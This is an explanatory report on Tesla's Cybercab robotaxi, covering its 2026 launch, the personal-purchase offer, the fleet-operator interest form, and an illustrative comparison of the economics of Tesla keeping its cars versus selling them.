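# Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs to fleet and transport operators

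## What the Cybercab is and what Tesla has said about selling it

The Cybercab is a small electric car that Tesla designed to drive itself. It seats two people and has no steering wheel or pedals. Since September 3, 2026, Tesla has used it to carry paying passengers in its ride-hailing service, Tesla Robotaxi, alongside the Model Y, a conventional car with a steering wheel. More generally, a robotaxi is any company's car that carries paying passengers without a human driver.

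Tesla has also begun to offer the Cybercab to other owners in two ways. In September it opened an interest form for fleet operators, meaning companies that own or manage many vehicles and earn money from their use. In November it invited a selected group of individuals to buy the car for personal use. The two offers are at different stages, and press reports have sometimes confused them.

### The car and the ride

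Passengers sit side by side on a bench facing a large touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, and the trunk holds luggage or a scooter, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*. When the rides began, Condon (2026) noted in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* that nothing in the cabin lets a passenger take over in an emergency. The car perceives the road with cameras alone, while Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, and Amazon's Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Tesla has also assembled a Cybercab with a steering wheel, Quartz (2026) reported in April, but it has offered buyers the version without one.

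InsideEVs, a news site for electric cars, has reported that Tesla made the Cybercab's battery pack easier to repair than the Model Y's and designed the car so that it could later use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are cheaper. Both would matter to a fleet operator, whose cars run all day.

Hogan recalls in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Musk originally promised a price below $30,000. The encyclopedia article *Tesla Cybercab* traces the car to a plan for a cheap mass-market car and a robotaxi with no steering wheel that would share one platform and one assembly line. In October 2022 Tesla said it expected cars on that platform to cost half as much as a Model 3 or Model Y. In a July 2026 interview, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, argued that outsiders underrate how cheaply and in what numbers Tesla can build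 the Cybercab more than they underrate its ability to drive, according to 李's Chinese-language summary, *特斯拉VP：五年内，自动驾驶和人形机器人将“彻底融入日常生活”*.

Passengers request a car in the Tesla Robotaxi app, which sends a Model Y or a Cybercab depending on the size of the group and which cars are free. At the September launch, riders could not choose a Cybercab. The car drives itself to the destination, as long as the trip stays inside the service area, the mapped zone where robotaxis are allowed to drive themselves.

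Much of the Cybercab's value to a buyer depends on those zones, because a car with no steering wheel is of no use outside them. When the Cybercab launched, the app offered driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of the service areas cover only small parts of these cities. The Miami zone, as Tesla mapped it in July, covered mostly West Miami and a strip toward two neighbouring suburbs. The cars keep to low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. Tesla also runs the service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car still carries a safety driver.

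Staying off highways can make a Cybercab trip much longer. One Austin rider said a trip to the Domain, a shopping district, took seventy minutes when it should have taken ten (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). This is a single anecdote from the second week of service, and Tesla may have widened the routes since. Still, a fleet operator who charges by the trip would want to know how often this happens.

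### Who buys the car, who runs it and who keeps the fare

Under the own-and-operate model, which Tesla uses today, one company owns the robotaxis, runs them and keeps the fares. Tesla has paid for the whole Cybercab before the first passenger gets in. It also has to park, charge, clean and repair the cars, which robotaxi companies do at sites called depots, and keep roughly the right number on the street at each hour. When a passenger pays $20, Tesla keeps all of it but has to cover these costs from it, and Tesla bears the loss when a car stands idle.

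Under the platform model, a fleet operator or an individual would buy the car from Tesla. Tesla would receive the purchase price at once and continue to supply the driving software and the app passengers use to book rides. The owner would maintain the car and bear the risk that it sits idle. Tesla would take a share of each fare, called the platform fee, and the owner would keep the rest. If the fee were 25%, for illustration, Tesla would receive $5 of a $20 fare and the owner would receive $15, from which the owner would have to recover the price of the car. Tesla would give up most of the fare but would no longer have to finance the fleet.

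Real arrangements can fall between the two. An owner might buy the car and pay Tesla to clean and charge it, or a fleet operator might pay Tesla a flat monthly fee for the software and run its own app.

A Cybercab that somebody buys for personal use belongs under neither heading, because nobody pays a fare. The owner buys the car, pays Tesla every month for the software, and rides in it. These sales can show whether a Cybercab keeps working when someone other than Tesla owns it, but they are very weak evidence of whether a fleet operator could make money with a hundred of them.

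### From the unveiling to the first paid rides

Musk presented the Cybercab on October 10, 2024, two months later than first planned, at an event called "We, Robot" on the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank, California. The event also featured a driverless van and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as a bartender (Fortune, 2024). Musk's pitch already included outside owners and was close to the platform model. According to Engadget, he described people owning several Cybercabs each and managing them as a small fleet that earned money through a ride-hailing network.

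Production took another eighteen months to begin. Quartz reports that the first prototype came off the line in Texas in February 2026 and that volume production started in April. "We have just started production of Cybercab," Musk told investors on the first-quarter earnings call. City AM's *Musk rolls out Cybercab after mixed Tesla results* also reports his earlier warning that output would be "very slow" at first and pick up towards the end of the year.

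The term "volume production" overstated what followed. In the July interview Moravy said that the line was running and more than 90% automated, but that the Cybercab was still in a testing phase ahead of mass production. Engineers used every car that came off the line as a test car, to train the driving software and look for faults in the build.

By October, Tesla listed the Texas factory's installed capacity for Cybercabs as more than 125,000 a year, according to the third-quarter results cited by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a report for Tencent News. Hogan, writing on the day of those results, put the number of Cybercabs Tesla had built at a few hundred. At 125,000 a year, the factory would build about 340 a day. Installed capacity describes the factory's equipment, so it is a poor guide to how many cars Tesla could have delivered to outside buyers in 2026.

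Tesla gave the first paid Cybercab rides in Austin on September 3, more than a year after it opened its Robotaxi service there in June 2025. The service started with safety drivers aboard, and Tesla later removed them. When the Cybercab rides began, Tesla was authorised to run 314 cars without a driver in Texas, only 45 of which were Cybercabs. Engadget, which took these numbers from The New York Times, added that it was unclear how many of the cars were carrying passengers and how many were out for testing. Condon cites the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker, which counted just over 200 driverless Teslas across all six cities, compared with more than 4,000 cars for Waymo.

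Use has since grown quickly. Tesla reported a total of nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September and said weekly mileage was rising at a double-digit percentage rate. By early December, InsideEVs reported more than 10 million autonomous miles. These totals cover the whole service, and the Model Y must account for much of the distance because the Cybercab joined late and in small numbers.

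Dallas was the second city to get the Cybercab. Musk announced the launch on the October earnings call (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*), and by early December InsideEVs listed the car as available there.

### What Tesla said on October 21

Talk of Tesla selling Cybercabs began with a reply to a shareholder question about Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software that Tesla sells to owners of its ordinary cars. Shareholders can submit questions before each earnings call, and one of the most popular for October 21, backed by about 1.1 million shares, was "When can we anticipate FSD unsupervised in customer cars?" FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. An unsupervised version would not need the driver to watch.

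Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, answered first and gave the second quarter of 2027. According to Lambert, the first step would be for owners to add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet. A privately owned Model Y would then drive itself only where Tesla Robotaxi already operates.

Moravy spoke next and said Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year" (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Moravy said the cars then coming out of the Texas factory were all going into Tesla's own fleet, but as the company grew it would mainly deliver cars designed for full autonomy to its customers, starting with the Cybercab. Tesla would "start small this year", use the first batch to learn about "delivery and ownership and fleet management and autonomous vehicles in customer hands", and then scale up. Musk immediately added that Tesla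 would keep most Cybercabs.

This is little basis for a business plan. "Trying to" describes an aim, and Moravy did not give a price, a number of cars, or the type of customer who would get them. Reports differed on the type of customer.

Moon (2026) wrote in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, for Engadget, that Tesla wanted to sell the cars "to other transport companies". Hogan wrote at InsideEVs that they would be delivered to private customers, who would more or less be beta testers. Potter wrote in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, for Motor1, that the cars would be in "customer driveways" by the end of the year. Dow also took Moravy to mean consumers. Mehrotra (2026) emphasized Musk's addition in *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* and told readers not to expect to own one.

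Moravy seems more likely to have been talking about private owners. The question was about "customer cars", which on a Tesla earnings call means cars that individual drivers have bought, and shareholders who own such cars have been asking it for years. Moravy continued Elluswamy's answer about those owners and referred back to it. The word "customers" came up repeatedly, and nobody mentioned a transport company, taxi firm or rental business.

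The best evidence for the other reading is the phrase "fleet management", since a person with one car has no fleet to manage. But Elluswamy had just described private cars joining a fleet that Tesla would manage, and Moravy said that the lessons would be about the things Elluswamy had mentioned, so the phrase can naturally be read as referring to that fleet, not a corporate buyer's. Engadget's version also agrees with its September report, written when Tesla was taking inquiries from anyone interested in helping to "build its robotaxi network". Engadget reasonably inferred from the inquiry form that the first sales would go to companies able to buy whole fleets. The same conclusion is hard to draw from the October answer, although the answer doesn't rule it out, since a company can be a customer too.

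What Tesla did next points the same way. The first offer to follow the call, three weeks later, was to individuals.

### The offer to individuals

On Friday, November 13, Tesla announced that it was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use. The price is $29,990, ten dollars under the limit Musk had promised. According to Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*, this makes the Cybercab the cheapest car Tesla has ever sold. Buyers must also take out an Autonomy Subscription for $299 a month, without which the car may not operate. Tesla said that deliveries could start as soon as December and that the car would work only in "supported service areas".

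The subscription costs $3,588 a year, or $17,940 over five years. That adds about 60% to the purchase price, before electricity, insurance and tyres. If a Cybercab owner stops paying, the car does not move, whereas the owner of an ordinary Tesla can let the FSD subscription lapse and drive by hand. Musk has called the monthly fee too high, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026), so it may come down.

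The restriction to service areas partly answers an objection that Dow raised on the day of the earnings call. Tesla was promising to deliver a car with no steering wheel by December, but in the same answer it had put off unsupervised driving in customers' cars until the middle of 2027, so it was unclear how an owner would use the car for the six months in between. The November terms imply that a privately owned Cybercab would drive where Tesla Robotaxi's cars drive, with software that already works there without supervision. An owner could therefore use the car, but only if their home and regular destinations were all inside one of the zones. This limit also suggests why Tesla chose its first buyers by invitation, since a general sale would have put cars in the hands of people who could not use them where they live.

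Even this narrower product was still unfinished three weeks later. At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and that wider sales would follow sometime in 2027. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* attributes the slow start to unfinished software, which an individual needs in order to use the car and "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". Musk expected Tesla to finish the software in "a week or two".

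Any self-driving car will occasionally stop in a situation it cannot handle, such as when it meets a badly parked truck or a closed lane. The owner of a Model Y can take over and drive around the obstacle, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel, so somebody has to free it remotely or come and fetch it. A company that runs its own robotaxis can have staff on hand for this, while a private owner has only what Tesla provides through software. A fleet operator would face the same problem across many cars, and would need either tools for moving stuck cars or a contract under which Tesla moves them.

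Levin points out that these would be the first cars without a steering wheel or pedals to be sold to the public. The sale also depends on the federal safety regulator's open inquiry into how Tesla determined that the car is road-legal.

By early December, Tesla had given selected individuals a price, a monthly fee and a delivery month, although Musk was still describing the first sales as yet to come. It had only invited fleet operators to get in touch. An inquiry commits neither side to a price or a date, and it leaves open how Tesla would divide the fares, which is what a fleet operator cares about most.

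## The case for Tesla keeping the cars

On the October 21 earnings call, Moravy said that Tesla was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. Right after that, Musk said that Tesla would mainly offer the Cybercab as "transport as a service", meaning that people would pay for rides in cars that Tesla owned. Hogan quotes him as saying that "the vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned." The cars that people might want to own would be the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster.

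For years Musk told Tesla owners that a Model 3 or Model Y could pay for itself by giving rides on Tesla's app. Hogan always found that idea odd and thinks the own-and-operate model makes more sense. Somebody has to charge, clean and maintain robotaxis, match them to demand and keep the right mix of vehicles on the street. Tesla's competitors all use dedicated taxis.

Musk's "vast majority" statement makes sales to fleet operators a sideline, but Tesla could still sell many cars. If Tesla built 125,000 Cybercabs a year, its installed capacity, and sold one in ten, outside owners would get 12,500 a year, about eleven times the number registered in Texas in late November.

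### The fares and costs of one car

Tesla has not separately reported what it spends on running a Cybercab, so any estimate has to start from assumed figures. The car's price is $29,990. Tesla's gross margin on cars, excluding sales of regulatory credits, was 18.1% in the third quarter, according to KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*. At that margin, a Cybercab would cost about $24,600 to build, though the first cars have probably cost more because their production line is running far below capacity. The price is the better figure for comparing keeping a car with selling it, because Tesla gives up that amount when it keeps one. Spread over five years of service, $30,000 comes to about $16 a day.

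Tesla also has to pay the cars' running costs. Each car needs a depot space, staff to look after it, and electricity. Tesla has some advantage over an outside owner on electricity because it runs its own charging network, which had 84,465 fast-charging stalls worldwide at the end of September, according to 苏. Someone has to clean the cabin and, with no driver aboard, check when it needs cleaning. Tesla must also pay remote staff to help when a car stops and cannot continue on its own. One person can cover many cars as long as few get stuck at once, so this cost should fall as the software improves and the fleet grows.

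Suppose all of this comes to $70 a day, and passengers pay $150 in fares. After subtracting that $70 and another $16 for the car, Tesla keeps $64. If Tesla had instead sold the car and charged a 25% platform fee, it would receive $37.50, and the owner would have $26.50 left after paying the same costs. By keeping the car, Tesla gets both amounts. On a slow day with $80 in fares, Tesla would lose $6 if it kept the car, but if it had sold the car, it would collect $20 and the owner would lose $26.

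By keeping a car, Tesla gains the profit that an outside owner would have made, but also takes on the losses that the owner would have borne. At these costs, an owner paying a 25% fee breaks even at about $115 a day in fares, so Tesla does better by keeping the car only if the car's fares usually exceed that. Utilisation, the share of a car's time or miles spent carrying paying passengers, matters a lot because the car and its depot space cost the same on a slow day as on a busy one.

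How much a Tesla robotaxi earns is harder to determine. Tesla told investors in October that it expects profits from running fleets to grow alongside its hardware profits, but it did not say when the fleet profits would become large.

### What ownership lets Tesla control

A fleet operator that loses money whenever a car is off the road has a reason to put off cleaning and repairs. Tesla has the same reason with its own cars, but it has much more to lose from a bad ride. Passengers will blame Tesla for a filthy cabin or a door that sticks, whoever owns the car, and a crash in one city can hurt the service in all of them. If Tesla owns the fleet, it can pull a car from service as soon as it suspects a problem and absorb the lost fares. With outside owners, it would have to write cleaning and repair standards into contracts, inspect the cars and enforce the standards against its own customers.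 Franchise businesses manage this, but it would be hardest at the start, when nobody yet knows what the standards should be.

Owning the cars also helps Tesla learn about the new vehicle. The Cybercab and the Model Y run the same software, Elluswamy said on the October call, but the Cybercab has a different body, with upward-opening doors and no mirrors. Tesla needs miles driven in Cybercabs to learn how the software handles that body and how the doors, brakes and tyres hold up when the car carries passengers all day.

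Tesla doesn't need to own a car to collect data from it, so this argument is easy to overstate. On the same call, Musk contrasted the Optimus robot with Tesla's cars, whose large existing fleet supplies training data. Customers own most of that fleet, and Tesla could require the same access to data from anyone who bought a Cybercab. The real gain from ownership is physical access. Engineers can bring in a car with a worn part, take it apart, and try a fix on fifty others the next week without asking anyone.

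Tesla can also send its own cars wherever it wants them. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a mid-November video of more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot, with a loaded car transporter nearby, ahead of the launch there. Tesla planned to start Cybercab rides in Miami on December 10. If demand there disappoints, Tesla can truck the cars elsewhere. It can also add 200 cars to a city where passengers wait too long. A fleet operator that had bought cars to serve that city would object, because each additional car would take some of its trips. An operator would probably want a limit on Tesla's fleet in a city before buying cars to serve it.

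The last advantage concerns days when the service does not run. A software fault, a flood or a regulator could stop every Cybercab at once, and an owner could not use a human driver instead because the car has no steering wheel. The legal risk is current, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab, with answers due on October 30.

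A fleet operator with 100 cars, each taking the $150 a day assumed above, would lose $15,000 in fares for every day of a shutdown while still paying for its depot and loans. It would probably seek compensation from Tesla or insist on a contract that promised it. When Tesla stops its own cars, it loses the fares too, but it owes nobody compensation for them. This also affects safety, because a company that owes outside owners money for each day of a stoppage has a reason to hesitate before ordering one.

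### How large the fleet is

Tesla Robotaxi started in Austin with only 10 to 12 Model Ys. Driverless rides began in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In October, Reuters reported in a story carried by KSL that the fleet had still grown more slowly than promised.

Since then the fleet has grown fast, at least by registrations. In early September, Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* counted 45 Cybercabs among the 420 Tesla robotaxis on Texas's register of driverless cars. Musk said on the October call that the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold since the launch, which fits the 573 registered by the end of that month. Tesla then added 200 in one batch on November 17 and 285 on Thanksgiving, November 26, according to state data reported in IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

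| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs registered in Texas | All Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 45 | 420 | Axios |
| November 17, before the new batch | 573 | 1,306 | IT之家 |
| November 17, after the new batch | 773 | 1,507 | IT之家 |
| November 26 | 1,107 | not reported | IT之家 |

The November 17 batch put Tesla ahead of Waymo, which had 1,321 cars on the Texas register. It also left Tesla's Texas fleet with more Cybercabs than Model Ys, 773 to 734.

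A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, however, and Texas lets Tesla maintain its own list. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Robotaxi Tracker, which relies partly on riders' sightings, counted just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in all cities on December 2, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Texas register alone would have held about 1,840 by then if the number of Model Ys had not changed. Several hundred registered cars were therefore probably parked, in testing, or too new for anyone to have seen.

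The mileage figures need similar care. Tesla's total reached nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, roughly eight times the figure a quarter earlier. Dallas accounted for 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between January 22 and October 18, second only to Austin, according to Tesla's first safety report on the service. Kothari points out that Tesla did not say whether the 10 million autonomous miles it announced on December 2 included miles with a safety driver or testing before paid rides began.

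The two totals may therefore measure different things. One questioner on the October call assumed driverless mileage was growing by 15% a week. If the running total had grown at that rate from the end of September, it would have reached about 7 million by December 2. Reaching 10 million would have required growth of almost 20% a week for nine weeks. That's possible with so many new cars, but supervised miles could also explain the difference.

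### While Cybercabs are scarce

The argument for keeping the cars is strongest while Cybercabs are scarce, because Tesla cannot run the ones it sells. Between the end of October and November 26, Tesla added 534 Cybercabs to the Texas register, or about 20 a day, while its installed capacity would allow about 340 a day. Registrations come in batches and some finished cars may never appear on the register, so this is only a rough measure of output. Even if output were three times the registration rate, the factory would be using less than a fifth of its capacity.

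Tesla has only partly explained what limits output. According to 苏, Tesla said with its October results that it was expanding its battery supply, so batteries may be one constraint. Speaking of Tesla's factories in general, Moravy said in October that the slowest step on the line or the supply of parts still limits output. Tesla also had its largest backlog of passenger-car orders in four years at the end of September. To the extent that the Cybercab and the other models share a battery supply, each Cybercab competes for batteries with a car that a customer has already ordered. That makes selling a Cybercab at $29,990 harder to justify, unless Tesla expects to earn much more from the buyer later.

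A few weeks between registration and first ride would be enough to explain why riders had seen fewer than half of the Cybercabs. Tesla had registered 573 by the end of October, and riders had logged 518 by the end of November, so they may have seen nearly all of the older cars and hardly any of the new ones. The gap could also mean that Tesla had more cars than it could use and would lose little by selling some, but the dates make this less likely. If the gap is still as wide in the spring, something other than the supply of cars must be limiting the service, such as depots, software or demand, and the scarcity argument will be much weaker.

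The shortage of Cybercabs should ease in any case. Tesla plans to wind down production of its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for Cybercabs. The Cybertruck also has an installed capacity of more than 125,000 a year, but more factory space will do little to raise output while Tesla uses so little of the capacity it already has. If batteries are the constraint and the Cybercab can use the same cells, winding down the Cybertruck may help more by freeing batteries, since a pickup needs a much larger pack than a two-seat car.

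The much bigger increase would come from Berlin. In November Tesla announced a €3 billion expansion of its factory there, including a plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year, with production starting in 2029. At that rate, a shortage of cars would no longer force Tesla to choose between running a car and selling it. Tesla would need to find enough passengers and pay for the fleet.

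### Paying for the fleet

The main objection to the own-and-operate model is that it ties up capital, since Tesla earns back the cost of each car one fare at a time.

A fleet of 100,000 Cybercabs would cost $3 billion at $30,000 a car, or about $2.5 billion if Tesla could build them for $24,600 each. That fleet would be about 90 times the number registered in Texas in late November. At November's pace of about 20 cars a day, Tesla was putting only about $220 million a year into Cybercabs.

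Tesla can afford the $3 billion that a hundred thousand Cybercabs would cost. It held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said it had also arranged to borrow up to $30 billion. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla spent $13.01 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to spend more than $20 billion over the full year. The Cybercabs would take about 15% of a budget that size, and Tesla could spread the purchase over several years.

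In October Tesla cut its capital spending forecast, which had stood at more than $25 billion since April. Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) notes that Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, so the cut does not show that it was holding back on robotaxis. In July Taneja had told investors that capital spending would grow for two or three years as Tesla expanded its Robotaxi fleet (quoted in CFO Dive, 2026). He said the money would also go to Optimus, a semiconductor plant, solar manufacturing, and computing for AI.

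These other projects are the better reason to worry about capital. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was $1.4 billion in the first quarter, minus $1.1 billion in the second and $1.5 billion in the third. The total, about $1.9 billion, is less than 100,000 Cybercabs would cost, though this is what was left after Tesla's spending on its fleet in those months.

Third-quarter cash flow was also weaker than it looked. According to Lambert's breakdown, $2.59 billion of the cash came from changes in working capital, which mostly reflect when bills and customers' payments fall due. Without those changes, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion. Tesla had also booked $3.67 billion of equipment and construction costs that it had not yet paid. So it would have to pay for a large fleet out of savings or borrowing, at least until the fleet earned enough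 to pay for new cars.

The $3 billion leaves out depots, chargers and the staff to run them. Tesla may not have to pay for all of these. The interest form it opened in September also invited people who want to build hubs and other infrastructure to service Cybercabs, according to Axios. Tesla could therefore own the cars and rent space in other companies' depots. This would reduce the capital it needs and leave it in control of the fleet.

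One of the targets in Musk's pay package is a million robotaxis in operation. At $30,000 each, a million Cybercabs would cost $30 billion, about two-thirds of Tesla's cash and as much as its entire new borrowing capacity. If the Berlin plant reached full output and Tesla kept every car, it would spend that much every year on the cars alone, 1.5 times its total planned capital spending for 2026. By then the fleet might earn enough to pay for its own growth. If it did not, Tesla would need lenders or outside buyers.

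## The case for selling to fleet operators

Tesla started looking for outside buyers on September 3, 2026, the day it gave the first paid Cybercab rides in Austin. It put a form on its website, under the heading "Help Us Build Our Robotaxi Network", that gave companies their first public way to ask about buying the car.

### The interest form

On the form, applicants give their name, email address, phone number, company and the region where they would like to operate. They then choose among four kinds of interest: "Cybercab fleet vehicle purchasing", "mobility hubs and infrastructure", event collaboration, and other. Alvarez (2026), in *Here's the form where you can order a Cybercab fleet from Tesla*, takes the hubs to be depots where Cybercabs would wait, charge and get serviced. Electrek's *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* reports that applicants can tick only one of the four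 boxes, while Teslarati's *Tesla hints its already prepping for Cybercab fleet orders* says they can tick several. If only one is allowed, a company that wants to both buy and house cars has to explain this in the notes.

On its support page, Tesla invites inquiries about "purchasing a fleet or an individual Cybercab vehicle for commercial purposes", so both a national rental company and a person who wants to run a single car commercially could apply.

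Tesla did not state the price, delivery date or minimum order, or indicate how it would divide the fares. Axios' *Entrepreneurs could hold the key to Tesla's Cybercab plans* lists the price and the division of fares as the main details missing from the offer. The $29,990 that Tesla has since asked individuals to pay may indicate the price for fleet operators, but Tesla has not said they would pay the same.

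Applicants also agree to receive information about Tesla's other products. Electrek suspects that Tesla partly wants a longer mailing list. That reading is cynical, but it's a good reason not to count completed forms as orders.

### Seven years of the same idea

At an investor event in April 2019, Musk first described a way for outside owners to earn fares, called the Tesla Network. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's app when they were not using them. Tesla would keep 25% to 30% of each fare, and Musk said an owner could make up to $30,000 a year. He also predicted "over a million robotaxis on the road" by 2020, according to Fortune. But no private owner had earned a fare this way when Tesla published its form in 2026.

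When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, he repeated his 2019 argument about idle cars. He told the crowd that cars sit unused for most of the day, so a car that could drive itself might get five or ten times as much use and be worth five or ten times as much. He also described people managing small fleets of Cybercabs.

In July 2025, Elon Musk said that owners would be able to add their Teslas to the network "confidently next year". He conceded that Tesla had not "thought hard" about the details and wanted the service to work first with cars fully under the company's control (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own*). Tesla has since moved the date to the second quarter of 2027.

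The idle-car argument hardly applies to a fleet operator. Someone who rents out a Model Y between commutes already has the car, so they make money whenever the fares exceed the cost of extra electricity, cleaning and wear. A fleet operator buys a Cybercab only to earn fares and has to recover the whole price from them. But a fleet operator is a better partner for Tesla than a private owner. A private owner may want the car on a Friday evening, when passengers want it too, while an operator will keep it on the road and has staff to look after it.

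### What Tesla would earn from a sold car

Tesla would first earn the margin on each Cybercab it sells, about $5,400 at the average margin on its cars. Individual buyers put down a $1,000 non-refundable deposit when they order, according to Potter in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*.

The Autonomy Subscription costs individuals $299 a month. In *Tesla's Cybercab*, Muller (2026), who obtained the sales agreements, reports that it covers connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including new tires and windshields, as well as software. Tesla can probably afford this for someone who rides 30 miles a day. A robotaxi that covers 150 miles a day would wear out its tires five times as fast, so Tesla would probably have to charge fleet operators more or leave maintenance out.

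Tesla would take its platform fee out of each fare. It has not named a rate for the Cybercab. Teslarati reports that investors have discussed buying groups of cars for Tesla's app and paying such a fee, but it doesn't give a figure either. A 25% fee, the bottom of the range Musk gave in 2019, would bring Tesla $37.50 a day from a car that collects $150 a day in fares.

Charging would add little to what Tesla earns from each car. The Cybercab has a 48-kilowatt-hour battery and a range of nearly 300 miles, so driving 150 miles a day would take about 25 kilowatt-hours. If Tesla made ten cents on each kilowatt-hour, it would earn $2.50 a day, and it would earn nothing from an operator with its own chargers. Tesla could also sell cleaning or crash repairs, but there is no good basis yet for estimating either.

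| Tesla's income from one sold car | When Tesla receives it | Illustrative total over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the sale | At delivery | $5,400 |
| Autonomy Subscription at $299 a month | Monthly | $17,900, before the cost of maintenance |
| Platform fee of 25% on $150 a day | With each fare | $68,400 |
| Charging 150 miles a day on Tesla's network | With each charge | $4,600 |

Most of these inputs are assumptions, but the fee would be the largest item even if it were somewhat lower. Tesla would therefore do well from a sale mainly if the buyer's car stayed busy. This is one of the better arguments for the platform model, because it gives Tesla a reason to keep improving the software and sending passengers to cars it no longer owns. Tesla's interests and the owner's don't match completely, since Tesla would take its share of the fares even if the owner made no profit.

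Tesla also cannot raise all of these charges at once, because the owner pays them out of the same fares. In the earlier example, a car takes in $150 a day and has $70 in running costs. Its owner keeps only $26.50 a day, or about $9,700 a year, roughly a third of what Musk promised in 2019. If the owner also had to pay the whole subscription, they would keep less than $17 a day, though part of the subscription would replace maintenance already included in the $70.

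### Money at delivery or fares over years

On the same figures, a car that Tesla keeps brings in $80 a day after running costs, so Tesla needs about ten months to recover the $24,600 that the car might cost to build. If Tesla sells the car, it is $5,400 ahead on the day of delivery and then collects $37.50 a day. Leaving aside the subscription and charging, the kept car catches up after about 23 months and has earned more in total from then on.

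The result depends heavily on fares. At $100 a day in fares, Tesla would clear $30 a day from a car it keeps and $25 from one it sells, so the kept car would need more than 16 years to catch up, which is longer than any taxi lasts. Selling therefore looks best in places where Tesla is unsure how many passengers it will find. Buyers can make the same calculation, which is why Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, distrusts the offer and compares it to the pitch that bankrupted MisterGreen, a leasing company.

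Sales would also let Tesla reinvest its money sooner. Selling 10,000 Cybercabs would bring in $300 million at once, enough to build about 12,000 more, whereas Tesla would need most of a year to recover their cost if it kept them. The faster return matters little while Tesla is short of cars and has plenty of cash, but it would matter much more if the Texas factory approached its installed capacity of 125,000 cars a year.

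Selling cars would also raise reported profit sooner, because Tesla could normally book the revenue at delivery, whereas the profit from a car it kept would arrive over several years. Selling half of 125,000 cars would bring in almost $1.9 billion a year in revenue and about $340 million in gross profit. Tesla's operating profit for the third quarter was $718 million, 56% less than a year earlier, according to 苏. An extra $340 million a year would help, but it would be a poor reason to sell cars that could earn more in service.

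### What fleet operators would bring

The most obvious benefit of selling to fleet operators is that they would bring capital. Axios suggests that Tesla could move billions of dollars in vehicles and infrastructure off its balance sheet and still control the network. Tesla can pay for its first hundred thousand cars without help, so the buyers' capital would matter most if it tried to build toward a million.

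Axios compares Tesla's plan to Amazon's Delivery Service Partner program, in which more than 4,000 independent businesses deliver Amazon's packages. Amazon supplies the customers, technology and logistics network, while the partners hire the drivers and run Amazon-branded vans. This let Amazon build a huge delivery network without employing every driver or owning every van.

The comparison holds only in part, because much of what Amazon hands over is hiring and managing drivers, and a Cybercab has no driver. An operator would still do the local work of parking, charging and cleaning the cars, and perhaps fetching the ones that get stuck. This work requires sites close to passengers with enough electrical power. Tesla itself has had trouble with such a site. Electrek reports that Tesla planned to lease a garage in downtown San Francisco and install chargers for robotaxis and ordinary Teslas,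 then dropped the plan on the day of a scheduled planning meeting.

But Tesla could rent depots without selling any cars, so the case for selling depends on what an owner would do better than a landlord or a contractor. When a car leaves the depot an hour late, its owner loses an hour of fares, while a contractor paid a fixed sum per car loses nothing. Owners would therefore have good reason to get cars out on time and find cheap parking, and they would quickly notice a broken charger. They may still skimp on cleaning, because bad reviews hurt Tesla more than they hurt the owners.

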